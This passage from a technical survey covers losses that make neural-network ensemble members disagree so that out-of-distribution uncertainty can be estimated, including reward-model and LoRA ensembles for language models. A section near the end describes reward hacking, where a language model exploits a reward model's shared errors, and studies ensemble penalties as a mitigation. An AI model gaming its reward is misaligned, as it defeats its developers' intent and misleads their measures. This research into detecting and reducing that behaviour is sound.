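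Their result supports the overall approach but doesn't isolate the effect of anchoring. The work also isn't fully independent of the original research, since Brintrup is also an author of the 2020 paper by Pearce and colleagues. To compare the losses, one could train three sets of autoencoders that differ only in their penalty and measure how much each set's accuracy improves when uncertain judgements are withheld.

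None of these studies tests the three losses on a large image classifier. The *probly* benchmark includes ImageNet, but only with regularised ensembles. These studies therefore don't show whether anchoring's large effect on noise, or its small effect on held-out classes, carries over to networks much larger than the one in the CIFAR-10 test, which has 8.7 million weights.

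## Losses that push ensemble members to disagree

Anchoring trains each member separately and changes only the point towards which the penalty pulls its weights. If the members still agree on OOD inputs, the loss can include a term that rewards disagreement or something that should cause it. This term has to make members differ on inputs nobody has collected yet without making them worse on in-distribution ones.

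### Enlarging the weights

The simplest method is weight decay in reverse. In 2023, de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification*, proposed training each member on

$$\text{Loss}_j = L(\theta_j)-\lambda\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\ln\theta_{j,k}^2$$

where $L$ is the data-fitting loss and $d$ is the number of weights. The second term falls as weights move away from zero. The factor $\lambda$ is a switch: it equals 1 while the data-fitting loss is at or below a threshold $\tau$, and 0 while the loss is above it. Weights therefore grow only as long as the network fits the data well enough.

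In the earlier linear model, $x_2$ is zero throughout training, so the data don't limit the growth of $\theta_2$. With $d=2$, gradient descent increases $\theta_2^2$ by twice the training time (the number of steps times the learning rate). After a training time of 10, a member whose $\theta_2$ started at 0.5 reaches 4.5, and one that started at $-0.5$ reaches $-4.5$. At a test input with $x_2=2$, their predictions differ by 18. The random starting weights determine the direction in which each member's $\theta_2$ grows, and the new term enlarges the difference between members.

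The disagreement grows without limit, so its size depends on how long training runs. These two members have a variance of 81 (dividing by $M$), whereas the Bayesian variance was 4 for a prior variance of 1. The ensemble variance can still be used to rank inputs by novelty, but it is not an estimate of posterior uncertainty.

For weights that the data do constrain, de Mathelin and colleagues derive how much variance each can have. In a linear model, if $s_k^2$ is the mean square of feature $k$ in training and $\theta_k^*$ is the correct weight, the variance between members is

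$$\sigma_k^2=\max\left(\frac{c}{s_k^2}-\theta_k^{*2},\;0\right)$$

where the constant $c$ depends on how much extra training loss the threshold allows. Suppose the mean squares are 1 and 0.01, the correct weights are 2 and 0, and the allowance is 0.02. The first weight then gets no variance and the second gets 2. This adds 0.02 to the variance at a typical training input, where $x_2=0.1$, but 8 at an input where $x_2=2$. The logarithm in the loss matters because it spreads the allowance over all the weak features. A plain sum of squares would spend it all on the weakest one, and the ensemble could miss a change in any other.

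The theorem assumes that members scatter around the correct weights, but the algorithm does not guarantee this. It pushes $\theta_1$ outwards in the same direction in every member, which adds error without adding disagreement.

Under unpenalised cross-entropy, growing weights caused overconfidence because they were the weights that affect predictions on the training data, and they grew in the same direction in every ensemble member. Anti-regularisation acts most strongly on weights that do not affect those predictions, and the directions of these weights differ between members.

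Softmax can still hide disagreement between members. Two regression models that output 20 and 35 clearly disagree, but if two classifiers favor the same class by logit margins of 20 and 35, both assign it a probability of almost exactly 1. De Mathelin and colleagues got negative results for this reason when they applied their method directly to classification, so they replaced softmax and cross-entropy with plain outputs trained on squared error. Their uncertainty score adds the variance between members to each member's squared distance from the ideal output for its chosen class. The score can therefore be high even when all members agree, if their outputs are far from that ideal.

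The method needs no OOD data, and the members can train in parallel. It needs a threshold, which the paper sets at 1.25 times the validation loss of an ordinary ensemble, so it requires training that ensemble first. This rule fails when the loss is negative, as the NLL can be in regression. For example, if the ordinary ensemble's loss is $-4$, the threshold is $-5$, which is stricter than what that ensemble reached. The method also worked poorly with convolutional layers, which have fewer weights to enlarge, so de Mathelin and colleagues recommend using it on fully connected layers placed on top of a convolutional network.

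### Maximising the entropy of the weights

The same group developed a related method that learns how far each weight can vary. de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization*, start from one trained network with weights $\bar w$ and draw new networks by adding random noise:

$$w_k=\bar w_k+\phi_k z_k$$

Each $z_k$ is a random draw with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\phi_k$ sets the spread of weight $k$. A second round of training adjusts the spreads to minimise

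$$\mathbb{E}_z\bigl[L(\bar w+\phi z)\bigr]-\lambda\sum_k\ln\phi_k^2$$

The first term is the average training loss of the noisy networks, which penalises noise in weights that affect that loss. The second is, up to constants, minus the entropy of the weight distribution, so it rewards noise in every weight. In linear regression, the best noise variance for weight $k$ is $\phi_k^2=\lambda/a_k^2$, where $a_k^2$ is the mean square of feature $k$. The noise in each weight therefore adds the same amount, $\lambda$, to the average training loss. In a deep network, the same reasoning gives a high noise variance to weights attached to units that the training data barely activate. The noisy networks therefore produce very different outputs on an OOD input that activates one of these units.

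This comes closer to a posterior than anti-regularisation does. If $\lambda$ equals the noise variance divided by the number of training points, and the features are uncorrelated, the spreads match the Bayesian posterior for a flat prior, one that treats all weights as equally plausible. With the four observations used earlier, $\theta_1$ has a variance of 0.25, compared with 0.2 for the posterior with a prior variance of 1 and 0.04 for anchoring. For a free weight like $\theta_2$, however, a flat prior puts no limit on the spread. One remedy in the paper is to clip the weights, which assumes that the true function does not change too steeply.

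Correlated features require a refinement. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in training, each looks important on its own, so both weights get a small spread, even though the data don't constrain the difference between the weights. De Mathelin and colleagues therefore use a singular value decomposition to rotate the noise so that it follows the directions in which each layer's inputs vary. They prove that in linear regression the rotated version has at least as much entropy for the same average training loss. It needs one pass over the training data, one decomposition per layer, and an extra matrix multiplication at every training step.

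The method trains one network instead of $M$, though each sampled network still has to be run at prediction time. Its developers report that, in an OOD detection benchmark with more than thirty competitors, it ranked among the top three in every configuration. They also plot results on two toy problems. In the first, which has two interleaved crescents of points, every member of an ordinary ensemble split the plane roughly in half, so the ensemble was confident in corners that contained no data, while the new method was uncertain there. In the second, a one-dimensional regression, all the methods plotted had almost the same uncertainty on the training domain, so a validation NLL would not have shown how much they differed outside it.

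### Repulsion between members

Neither of these methods compares members with one another. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, add a force that pushes members apart whenever their weights come close. Closeness is measured by a kernel, $k(w_i,w_j)=e^{-\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert^2/h}$, which is 1 for identical weights and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the bandwidth $h$. Each step moves member $i$ in the direction

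$$\nabla\ln p(w_i\mid\text{data})-\frac{\sum_j\nabla_{w_i}k(w_i,w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i,w_j)}$$

The first term is the usual step towards a MAP estimate. The second term points towards nearby members, so subtracting it moves the member away from them.

The title's claim that such ensembles are Bayesian holds in the limit of infinitely many members. The second term estimates how the members are distributed, and in this limit the estimate becomes exact and the members converge to the posterior. A small ensemble can be far from this limit. In the one-weight model of the first section, the posterior has mean 1 and variance 0.5. Two members with bandwidth $h=0.5$ settle at 0.63 and 1.37, which gives a variance of 0.27 even with the divisor $M-1$. No fixed bandwidth gives more than 0.28, and with $h\ge1$ the repulsion is too weak and both members end at 1. The common rule of setting the bandwidth from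 the median distance between members prevents this collapse because the kernel narrows as members approach each other.

Distance between weights can also be misleading, because members that differ only by swapped hidden units are far apart but make identical predictions. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also define a version that compares the members' outputs on a batch of training inputs and updates the weights to push those outputs apart. In their one-dimensional regression example, this function-space version came closer to a long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run than ordinary ensembles or weight repulsion, which underestimated uncertainty in the gap between data points.

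Function-space repulsion on training inputs cannot change free weights, because they do not affect the outputs being compared. In the linear model, it never moves $\theta_2$, so each member keeps its random starting value, as it does under the unconstrained loss. Weight repulsion does push the values of $\theta_2$ apart. The difference is smaller in a deep network, where most weights affect training outputs at least slightly, but pushing members apart on training inputs is still an indirect way to make them differ on out-of-distribution inputs.

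Both versions require the members to train together and exchange weights or outputs at every step. For five members, that means ten pairwise comparisons per step and five networks in memory at once.

### Disagreement on chosen inputs

The most direct approach is to pick inputs outside the training data and penalise agreement on them. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2020) drew such inputs at random from the whole input space and rewarded variance between the members' predictions there. For regression, the loss has the form

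$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}L(\theta_j)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bigl(f_j(x')-\bar f(x')\bigr)^2\right]$$

where $x'$ is a random input, $f_j$ is member $j$'s prediction and $\bar f$ is the average. In the linear model, the random inputs have nonzero values of $x_2$, so the reward pulls the members' values of $\theta_2$ apart, and no data oppose it. As with anti-regularisation, the difference grows for as long as training continues.

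A penalty that fades as predictions separate avoids this. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, describe an earlier method, DENN, which adds noise to training inputs and compares each member with a fixed reference network $g$. For each noisy input the penalty is

$$\lambda\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert f_j(x')-g(x')\rVert^2}{2\delta^2}\right)$$

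With $\lambda=\delta=1$, the penalty is 1 when a member's prediction equals the reference network's, 0.61 when the two differ by 1, and 0.01 when they differ by 3. Each member's penalty depends only on its own prediction and the reference network's, so members can train separately. However, members can all differ from the reference in the same way. If every member predicts $g(x')+3$, both the penalty and the variance between members are almost zero.

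Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensemble members to disagree on unlabelled inputs from a sample expected to contain OOD examples. The penalty for two members is the negative log of the probability that labels drawn independently from their predictions would differ. With two classes, if the members give the first class probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the penalty is $-\ln\bigl(p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)\bigr)$. It is 1.71 if both members say 0.9, and 0.20 if one says 0.9 and the other 0.1. The method requires someone to collect these inputs, but not to label them.

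All these methods depend on how well the chosen inputs represent the real ones. Suppose a third feature, $x_3$, is zero in both the training data and the chosen inputs. The penalty then has no effect on $\theta_3$, and the members disagree about a real input with $x_3=2$ only as much as their starting weights differ. Random pixels pose this problem for photographs, because an unfamiliar animal resembles a familiar one far more than it resembles noise. The chosen inputs can also be too close to the training data. If an unlabelled sample contains many ordinary images, the penalty makes at least some members wrong about them.

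Danesh and colleagues try to detect a poor choice of inputs. They train a robot's controller in simulation, along with an ensemble of networks that predict future reward, and penalise good predictions on data from simulations with altered physics. They then measure the ensemble's variance on a small set of recordings from the real setting. If the variance is high, they add the altered simulations to the ordinary training data, alter the physics further and train again. Variance that never falls suggests the simulations do not cover the real conditions. Danesh and colleagues report reliable OOD detection on simulated robots and a four-legged one. The check requires data from the place where the robot will work, which someone preparing for unknown inputs would lack.

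### Training on the combined prediction

It might seem better to train the members directly on what users care about, the error of their average. For squared error, as noted earlier, this is the average member error minus the variance between members:

$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(f_j-y)^2-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(f_j-\bar f)^2$$

Minimising the left side gives diversity the same weight as accuracy, so members can make arbitrarily large errors as long as those errors cancel. Suppose the target is 0 and two members predict $+3$ and $-3$. The average member error is 9, but the variance is also 9, so the ensemble's error is 0. Predictions of $+300$ and $-300$ would do equally well. The gradient with respect to each member's prediction is $\frac{2}{M}(\bar f-y)$, which is the same for every member and zero here, so gradient descent leaves both predictions unchanged.

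Jeffares and colleagues (2023) described a behaviour they called learner collusion, in which joint training inflates the members' apparent diversity by giving them errors that cancel on the training data. These errors may no longer cancel on new inputs. For example, if two members have errors of $+3$ and $-3$ on the training data but $+3.5$ and $-2$ on a new input, the ensemble's squared error rises from 0 to 0.56. Collusion also makes disagreement useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because members that are always 3 too high and 3 too low have a variance of 9 on every input.

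Intermediate losses subtract only a fraction $\beta$ of the variance from the average member error. If two members lie at distance $r$ on either side of the target, this loss is $(1-\beta)r^2$. Any $\beta$ below 1 pulls them towards the target, though only weakly when $\beta$ is close to 1. At $\beta=1$ the loss does not depend on $r$, and above 1 it falls without limit as the members move apart. Negative correlation learning uses the same idea, penalising positively correlated errors on the training data.

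Classification adds an obstacle because probabilities cannot exceed 1. In regression, one member's overestimate can offset another's underestimate, but a classifier that is already confident in the correct class has little room to do so. For example, if five members each give the correct class a probability of 0.98, making two of them drop to 0.58 lowers the average to 0.82, and raising the other three to 1 would bring it back only to 0.83. Large networks usually classify nearly all their training examples correctly and confidently, so forcing them to disagree on those examples mostly means making some members worse. Abe and colleagues found that encouraging diversity could harm ensembles of large classifiers, even though it helped ensembles of small networks.

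D'Angelo and Fortuin worry instead about too little diversity. They cite evidence that, as networks grow, an ensemble's test error approaches that of a single network, and conclude that large networks need help to stay diverse. The two positions are compatible if the effect of diversity depends on where it appears. Disagreement on training inputs lowers accuracy, but ensemble members can differ in weights that those inputs don't constrain without losing accuracy on them. Prediction error on labelled test data is also a different measure from OOD detection performance.

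### Results on the same tasks

In their paper on anti-regularisation, de Mathelin and colleagues compared several of these methods on the same data. The first task was to count vehicles in pictures from traffic cameras. Each ensemble had five small networks, which took features from a pretrained image network as input. The OOD pictures came from cameras not used in training, from moments when a bus blocked much of the view, or from a rainy afternoon when raindrops on the lens blurred the view. The table gives the NLL, averaged over five runs.

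| Ensemble | New cameras | Bus in view | Rain | Familiar cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.04 | 3.66 | 2.25 | 1.03 |
| Anchored | 6.03 | 3.86 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| Variance on random inputs | 6.24 | 3.66 | 2.32 | 1.04 |
| Negative correlation | 5.97 | 4.02 | 2.30 | 1.04 |
| Weight repulsion | 5.05 | 3.67 | 2.22 | 1.06 |
| Anti-regularised | 3.64 | 2.99 | 2.33 | 1.18 |

The anti-regularised ensemble did much better than the others on new cameras and on buses, but somewhat worse on familiar cameras. On rain, its NLL was slightly worse than the ordinary ensemble's, but its calibration error was lower (0.07 against 0.12). Weight repulsion helped only on new cameras. Rewarding variance on random inputs did not help, as one would expect if random inputs look nothing like a new street.

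The difference in tuning favours the anti-regularised ensemble in this comparison. Its threshold deliberately accepts a higher loss on familiar data, while the group tuned the penalties of the anchored, random-input and negative-correlation ensembles on held-out familiar data. Those data cannot determine a suitable prior variance for free weights, so the anchored ensemble's near tie with the ordinary one may reflect the tuning as much as the loss. The result still suggests that anchoring tuned this way improves little on an ordinary ensemble.

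The second comparison tested image classifiers. Networks trained on Fashion-MNIST clothing had to detect MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs as out-of-distribution, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 had to detect SVHN house numbers and CIFAR-100 photographs. The CIFAR-10 ensemble members were small networks on top of one shared, pretrained convolutional network. All figures except accuracy are AUROCs.

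| Ensemble | Clothing vs digits | Clothing vs photographs | Accuracy on clothing | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, cross-entropy | 0.627 | 0.897 | 89.2% | 0.909 | 0.864 |
| Anchored | 0.687 | 0.888 | 89.1% | 0.910 | 0.865 |
| Variance on random inputs | 0.608 | 0.894 | 88.7% | 0.913 | 0.863 |
| Negative correlation | 0.689 | 0.915 | 86.1% | 0.913 | 0.863 |
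| Weight repulsion | 0.709 | 0.901 | 89.1% | 0.912 | 0.864 |
| Ordinary, squared error | 0.930 | 0.965 | 88.6% | 0.859 | 0.777 |
| Anti-regularised | 0.974 | 0.977 | 87.2% | 0.926 | 0.827 |

Most of the paper's headline gain on digits, from 0.627 to 0.974, came from changing the loss and uncertainty score rather than from enlarging the weights. An ordinary ensemble with the same squared-error loss and score reached 0.930, and the remaining gain of 0.044 is smaller than that ensemble's standard deviation between runs, 0.053. For ensembles trained on CIFAR-10, changing the loss and score lowered performance. Enlarging the weights more than made up for this on house numbers but not on CIFAR-100, where the anti-regularised ensemble did worse than every ensemble trained with cross-entropy. Of the four OOD sets, CIFAR-100 is the most similar to the training data, so this is another method whose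 benefit did not extend to near-OOD inputs.

The methods that kept cross-entropy differed by at most 0.004 on the CIFAR-10 tasks. On clothing against digits, the gains from anchoring and repulsion were about as large as the variation between runs. Of these methods, only negative correlation, which acts on the training inputs themselves, lost much accuracy (about three percentage points).

### Diversity among last-layer heads

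Training several whole networks often takes too much compute. A last-layer ensemble instead trains one network, the backbone, with several small output layers, or heads, and uses their disagreement as the uncertainty estimate. All the heads share a single pass through the backbone. But they tend to become copies of one another. If the backbone is frozen and each head is linear, cross-entropy has no separate minima, so training moves all the heads towards the same classifier.

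Repulsion pushes ensemble members apart, and researchers have applied it to weights, internal features, input gradients and outputs, according to *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024). Klein's *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes fine-tuning a pretrained network with repulsion between the outputs of its heads. Of the uncertainty methods he compared on small processors, these ensembles were the fastest at prediction time.

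Gillis and Spadon (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, use a different penalty. Each of $K$ heads first computes $D$ numbers from the backbone's features and then turns them into class scores. Let $Z$ be the table of all $KD$ numbers for $N$ training examples, with each column's mean subtracted. The loss is cross-entropy plus $\lambda_\text{cov}$ times

$$\frac{1}{KD}\left\lVert\frac{1}{N}Z^TZ-I\right\rVert^2$$

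where $I$ is the identity matrix and the bars mean "add up the squares of all the entries". The penalty is zero when every number has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with all the others. If two heads computed one number each and the numbers were identical, with variance 1, the penalty would be 1.

The older penalty makes the heads' weight vectors perpendicular. Gillis and Spadon found that this can leave predictions unchanged, just as weight repulsion can. In heads with two layers, perpendicular first-layer weights gave no more functional diversity than training without a penalty, because the second layer undid the difference. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for the older penalty and the second is for the covariance penalty at $\lambda_\text{cov}=0.5$. The uncertainty score is mutual information.

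| Backbone and training data | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD | In-distribution calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.843 / 0.858 | 0.892 / 0.912 | 0.044 / 0.008 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.878 / 0.881 | 0.922 / 0.946 | 0.029 / 0.034 |
| Small network, five CIFAR-10 classes | 0.644 / 0.591 | 0.679 / 0.605 | 0.135 / 0.090 |
| Small network, digits 0–4 | 0.931 / 0.931 | 0.992 / 0.978 | 0.001 / 0.009 |
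| Digits 0–4, backbone and heads trained together | 0.916 / 0.969 | 0.982 / 0.992 | 0.002 / 0.061 |

On the two strong backbones, the covariance penalty improved far-OOD detection without lowering accuracy. On the small CIFAR-10 network, it increased the variance between heads on familiar images about 170-fold, but detection fell below that of a single network (0.623 near and 0.723 far). More disagreement helps only if it grows more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, and this penalty acts on the training examples. Gillis and Spadon attribute the difference to the quality of the backbone's features, which the heads cannot improve. Their results on three further backbones, which were trained to resist adversarial examples and were 87% to 90% accurate, fit this explanation. Far-OOD detection was worse than with the standard backbone, but the covariance penalty still beat the older penalty.

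The added diversity improved calibration in some settings and worsened it in others. Averaging heads that disagree lowers confidence, which should help an overconfident ensemble and hurt one that is already well calibrated. The last row of the table fits this explanation. Accuracy there was 99.9%, so the calibration error of 0.061 must come almost entirely from too little confidence. The rise in error is about thirtyfold, although Gillis and Spadon call it small. Too strong a penalty does more damage. On ResNet-18, $\lambda_\text{cov}=4$ raised the calibration error to 0.206 and reduced the AUROC to 0.765 on near-OOD images and 0.833 on far-OOD images.

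On the small CIFAR-10 network, a full deep ensemble of ten separate networks was better calibrated than ten heads trained with the covariance penalty, with a calibration error of 0.035 against 0.090. Full deep ensembles also beat single networks on far-OOD images in the ImageNet benchmark of Hofman and colleagues. For detection alone, even the successful 32-head result on ResNet-18 was almost the same as using the top probability of the original network, which needs no extra heads and gave an AUROC of 0.859 on near-OOD images and 0.909 on far-OOD images. Measuring the distance to the nearest training examples in the backbone's features did better than both, with 0.887 and 0.934, but it requires storing features for the whole training set.

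## Ensembles built on pretrained language models

Few groups can afford to train even one large language model from scratch, so the members of a language model ensemble usually share one pretrained network. Each member has only a small part of its own, such as an output head or an adapter, which makes a small trainable change to the network's weights. Sharing a network limits how much the members' predictions can differ, whatever the training loss.

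### Limits set by the shared network

Let $z(x)$ be the embedding of an input $x$, the vector that the frozen network passes to the heads. Each head's only input is $z(x)$, so it makes the same prediction for any two inputs with the same embedding. For a linear head with weights $w_j$, the predictions for $x$ and $x'$ differ by $w_j\cdot(z(x)-z(x'))$, which is at most the length of $w_j$ times the distance between the embeddings.

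Suppose the heads agree on a familiar question, and the network places an unfamiliar one 0.05 away. If every $w_j$ has length 2, each head's prediction changes by at most 0.1 between the two questions, so any two heads can differ by at most 0.2 on the unfamiliar one. An anchored loss can't help here. The dogs that Li and colleagues' network confused with cats would cause the same problem for any set of heads on that network.

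Anchoring can help when an unfamiliar input activates a feature that was inactive throughout the heads' training data, because that data does not constrain the heads' weights on that feature.

### Shared and separate anchor points

Two penalties used in fine-tuning both measure the squared distance from the starting weights. One pulls every member towards the same pretrained weights, as the regularised loss would if it used those weights in place of zero. This preserves what the network learned in pretraining but gives no diversity. The other pulls each new head towards its own random starting weights, as the anchored loss does.

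For a free weight with a pretrained value of 3, and three members with random draws of $-1$, 0 and 1, the choices give:

| The penalty pulls each member towards | Final values | Variance (dividing by $M-1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| The pretrained value | 3, 3, 3 | 0 |
| Its own random draw | −1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The pretrained value plus its own random draw | 2, 3, 4 | 1 |

The method in the last row keeps the pretrained value on average and still gives diversity, but large random draws would damage what the network learned in pretraining. A new head has no pretrained values, so its anchor point can be purely random. Freezing the shared network is equivalent to using the method in the second row with an infinitely strong penalty.

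Adapters are less straightforward. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, $BA$. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 32,768 numbers instead of 4.2 million. $A$ usually starts at random values and $B$ at zero, so every member initially gives the same outputs as the pretrained network.

In the linear model, a rank-one adapter changes the two weights by $ba_1$ and $ba_2$. Because $x_2$ is always zero in training, $a_2$ stays at its random starting value. If fine-tuning has to raise the first weight by 0.1, and $a_1=1$ in every member, then $b=0.1$. Members with $a_2$ at $-1$, 0 and 1 therefore change the second weight by $-0.1$, 0 and 0.1. If the pretrained network already fits the data, $b$ stays at zero and the members are identical. A penalty that pulls an adapter towards its own starting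 values also pulls $b$ towards zero, so it can reduce the members' disagreement over the second weight.

### The loss of a reward-model ensemble

Many ensembles of this kind are reward models, which score a language model's answers. They learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, and developers then train the language model to give high-scoring answers. Developers usually assume that people prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))$, where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$.

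*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models by researchers at ETH Zurich, trains each head $j$ on

$$\text{Loss}_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum-\ln\sigma(r_j^+-r_j^-)+\frac{\lambda_\text{anc}}{d}\lVert\theta_j-\theta_{\text{init},j}\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_\text{cen}}{n}\sum(r_j^++r_j^-)^2$$

The sums run over the $n$ comparisons, $r_j^+$ and $r_j^-$ are the rewards for the preferred and the rejected answer, and $d$ is the number of weights in the head.

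The first term is the cross-entropy for preferences. Rewards of 1 and $-1$ give the preferred answer a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13.

The second term pulls the head towards its own initial weights. According to *RewardUQ*, this preserves diversity. However, the optimiser's weight decay is set to zero, so weights that the data don't affect would keep their initial values even without the term. The term therefore mainly restrains the weights that the data change.

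The pull is also much weaker than the Bayesian derivation requires. With 62,000 training comparisons and a head of about 140,000 weights (roughly what an embedding of 1,000 numbers needs), $\lambda_\text{anc}=1$ corresponds to a prior variance of 1.1, but random initialisation gives the head's first-layer weights a variance of only 0.002. The anchor points are therefore far closer together than draws from the prior implied by the penalty, so the spread of the heads does not approximate the posterior for that prior.

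The third term centres the rewards around zero. It is needed because the first term depends only on the difference between two rewards. Suppose one head gives two answers rewards of 1 and $-1$, and another gives them 11 and 9. Both heads give the first answer a probability of 0.88 of being preferred. But the standard deviation between the heads is 7.1 for each answer, so the ensemble's uncertainty is high even though the heads agree on the preference. The centring term is zero for the first head and 400 for the second. Even with $\lambda_\text{cen}=0.01$, it adds 4 to the second head's loss.

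Anchoring could make this problem worse. The constant added at the end of each head shifts both rewards equally, so the preference term does not constrain it. Without centring, each head would keep its own random constant, and the heads' rewards would differ by offsets that have no effect on preferences.

The preference term also allows each head to add a different constant to its rewards for every prompt. The centring term acts only on training comparisons, so the heads' constants could differ again on unfamiliar prompts. These constants cancel in the difference $r_j^+-r_j^-$, so its spread across heads avoids the problem on any input, but it can only be used to compare answers to the same prompt.

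### Comparing uncertainty methods for reward models

*RewardUQ* compares four methods:

| Method | Source of the uncertainty | Largest base model (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 small networks on a shared embedding | 32 billion |
| Adapter ensemble | 8 LoRA adapters of rank 16, each with a linear head | 4 billion |
| Dropout | 20 random masks applied to one fine-tuned model | 4 billion |
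| Bayesian linear head | An approximate posterior for one linear head | 32 billion |

The base models were generic Qwen 3 language models and versions of them that their developers had already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. The experiments used three training sets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a collection of preferences.

Each method gives every answer an interval around its reward, and a prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers do not overlap. The main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

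$$\frac{\text{confident and correct}}{\text{correct}+0.2\times\text{wrong}}-\frac{\text{confident and wrong}}{\text{wrong}+0.2\times\text{correct}}$$

If a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, and is confident in 40 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones, it scores $40/84-5/36=0.34$.

The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it when both were trained on the UltraFeedback data. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. Both head methods did much better on a network already trained to predict preferences than on generic networks, where they did worse than adapters and dropout, which also change the network's internal weights. This fits the limit described above, that heads can use only the distinctions the embedding contains.

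Calibration error was typically below 0.10 and differed little between methods. The head ensemble on the generic 32-billion-parameter model was an exception, as its confidence bounds became much less reliable. Gains in the main score diminished as models grew larger, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of anchoring. For the head ensemble, the researchers chose $\lambda_\text{anc}$ from 0, 0.1 and 1 together with the learning rate and the centring strength. The search selected zero for two of the ten base models, so anchoring was not always worthwhile by the search's criteria. For adapters, the options did not include zero. An experiment to isolate the effect would train the same heads with $\lambda_\text{anc}=0$, with a pull towards zero, and with a pull towards their own initial values, and hold everything else fixed. It would also need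 to test unfamiliar prompts, because the search used only familiar validation data.

### Avoiding uncertain rewards and seeking them out

A language model trained against a reward model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, producing answers that score highly but that people would not prefer. This is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models from different random seeds and penalised answers on which the models disagreed. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) also tested ensembles, and concluded that they reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

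Subtracting the standard deviation of an ensemble's rewards from their mean penalizes answers the reward models disagree on, but it doesn't correct errors they share. For example, three reward models might give answer A rewards of 2, 2 and 2, and answer B rewards of 6, 1 and 2. B has the higher mean, 3, but subtracting the standard deviation lowers its score to 0.35, so A wins. If all three models have learned to overrate long answers, they might give a long, bad answer C rewards of 5, 5 and 5. The penalty is then zero, and C wins.

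*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes disagreement between judges as informative about errors specific to one judge, but not about errors that all judges share. It reports that in earlier experiments, ensembles helped most when their members already differed before reward-model fine-tuning. Members that share a pretrained network are likely to share its errors.

Despite this, researchers have kept using shared networks. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses an ensemble of ten linear heads on a single two-billion-parameter Gemma model. The researchers first trained the whole model with one head until its loss fell to 0.3, then added nine more heads, froze the model and trained the heads. Each head has only 2,048 weights, so the ensemble takes up about as much storage as one model. However, training moves linear heads on a frozen network towards the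 same solution, so their disagreement may largely reflect how early training stopped.

Exploration methods ask people to compare answers with uncertain rewards, rather than avoiding those answers, because the comparisons should improve the reward model most. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla et al., 2024) did this with an ensemble of small heads on a pretrained model. According to *RewardUQ*, this line of work makes better use of human labels, and later versions replaced the ensemble with a Bayesian linear head. False agreement between heads harms exploration more than false disagreement does, because people are not asked about an error that all heads share, while false disagreement only leads to a few unnecessary labels.

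### How much diversity adapters keep

LoRA ensembles have become a standard way to estimate a language model's epistemic uncertainty. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) uses five rank-8 adapters that differ only in their random seeds, and measures how much the meanings of their answers vary. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) treats the adapters as samples from a posterior and computes the mutual information between them for each token (a word or part of a word). The example with $b$ and $a_2$ gives a reason to doubt these estimates, because the adapters' spread depends on how far fine-tuning had to move the pretrained weights.

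*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures how much sharing reduces an ensemble's spread, defined as the members' average loss minus the loss of their combined prediction. The combined prediction is the average of the members' log probabilities, rescaled. For two members with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the spread at one position is $-\ln\sum_y\sqrt{p(y)\,q(y)}$. It is zero if they agree, and 0.11 nats if their probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5).

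Researchers trained small models that predict text byte by byte, split some training runs in two partway through, and compared each resulting pair of models with a pair trained separately from the start. Their table covers models with about 3 million to 170 million parameters.

| How the pair was made | Share of the independent pair's spread |
|---|---|
| Split after 0.5% of training | 90–95% |
| Split after 2.5% | 83–89% |
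| Split after 12.5% | 66–70% |
| Split after 62.5%, all weights trained | 25–38% |
| Split after 62.5%, LoRA adapters only | 9–18% |

Sharing most of the training run removed most of the spread, and training only adapters removed more than half of what was left. Raising the adapters' rank did not restore the spread. Even the adapters' combined prediction had a higher loss than one fully trained continuation. There was only one pair for each rank and model size, and the adapters used different optimiser settings, so the last two rows do not isolate the effect of low rank. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues do not generalise the figures to every method with a shared network.

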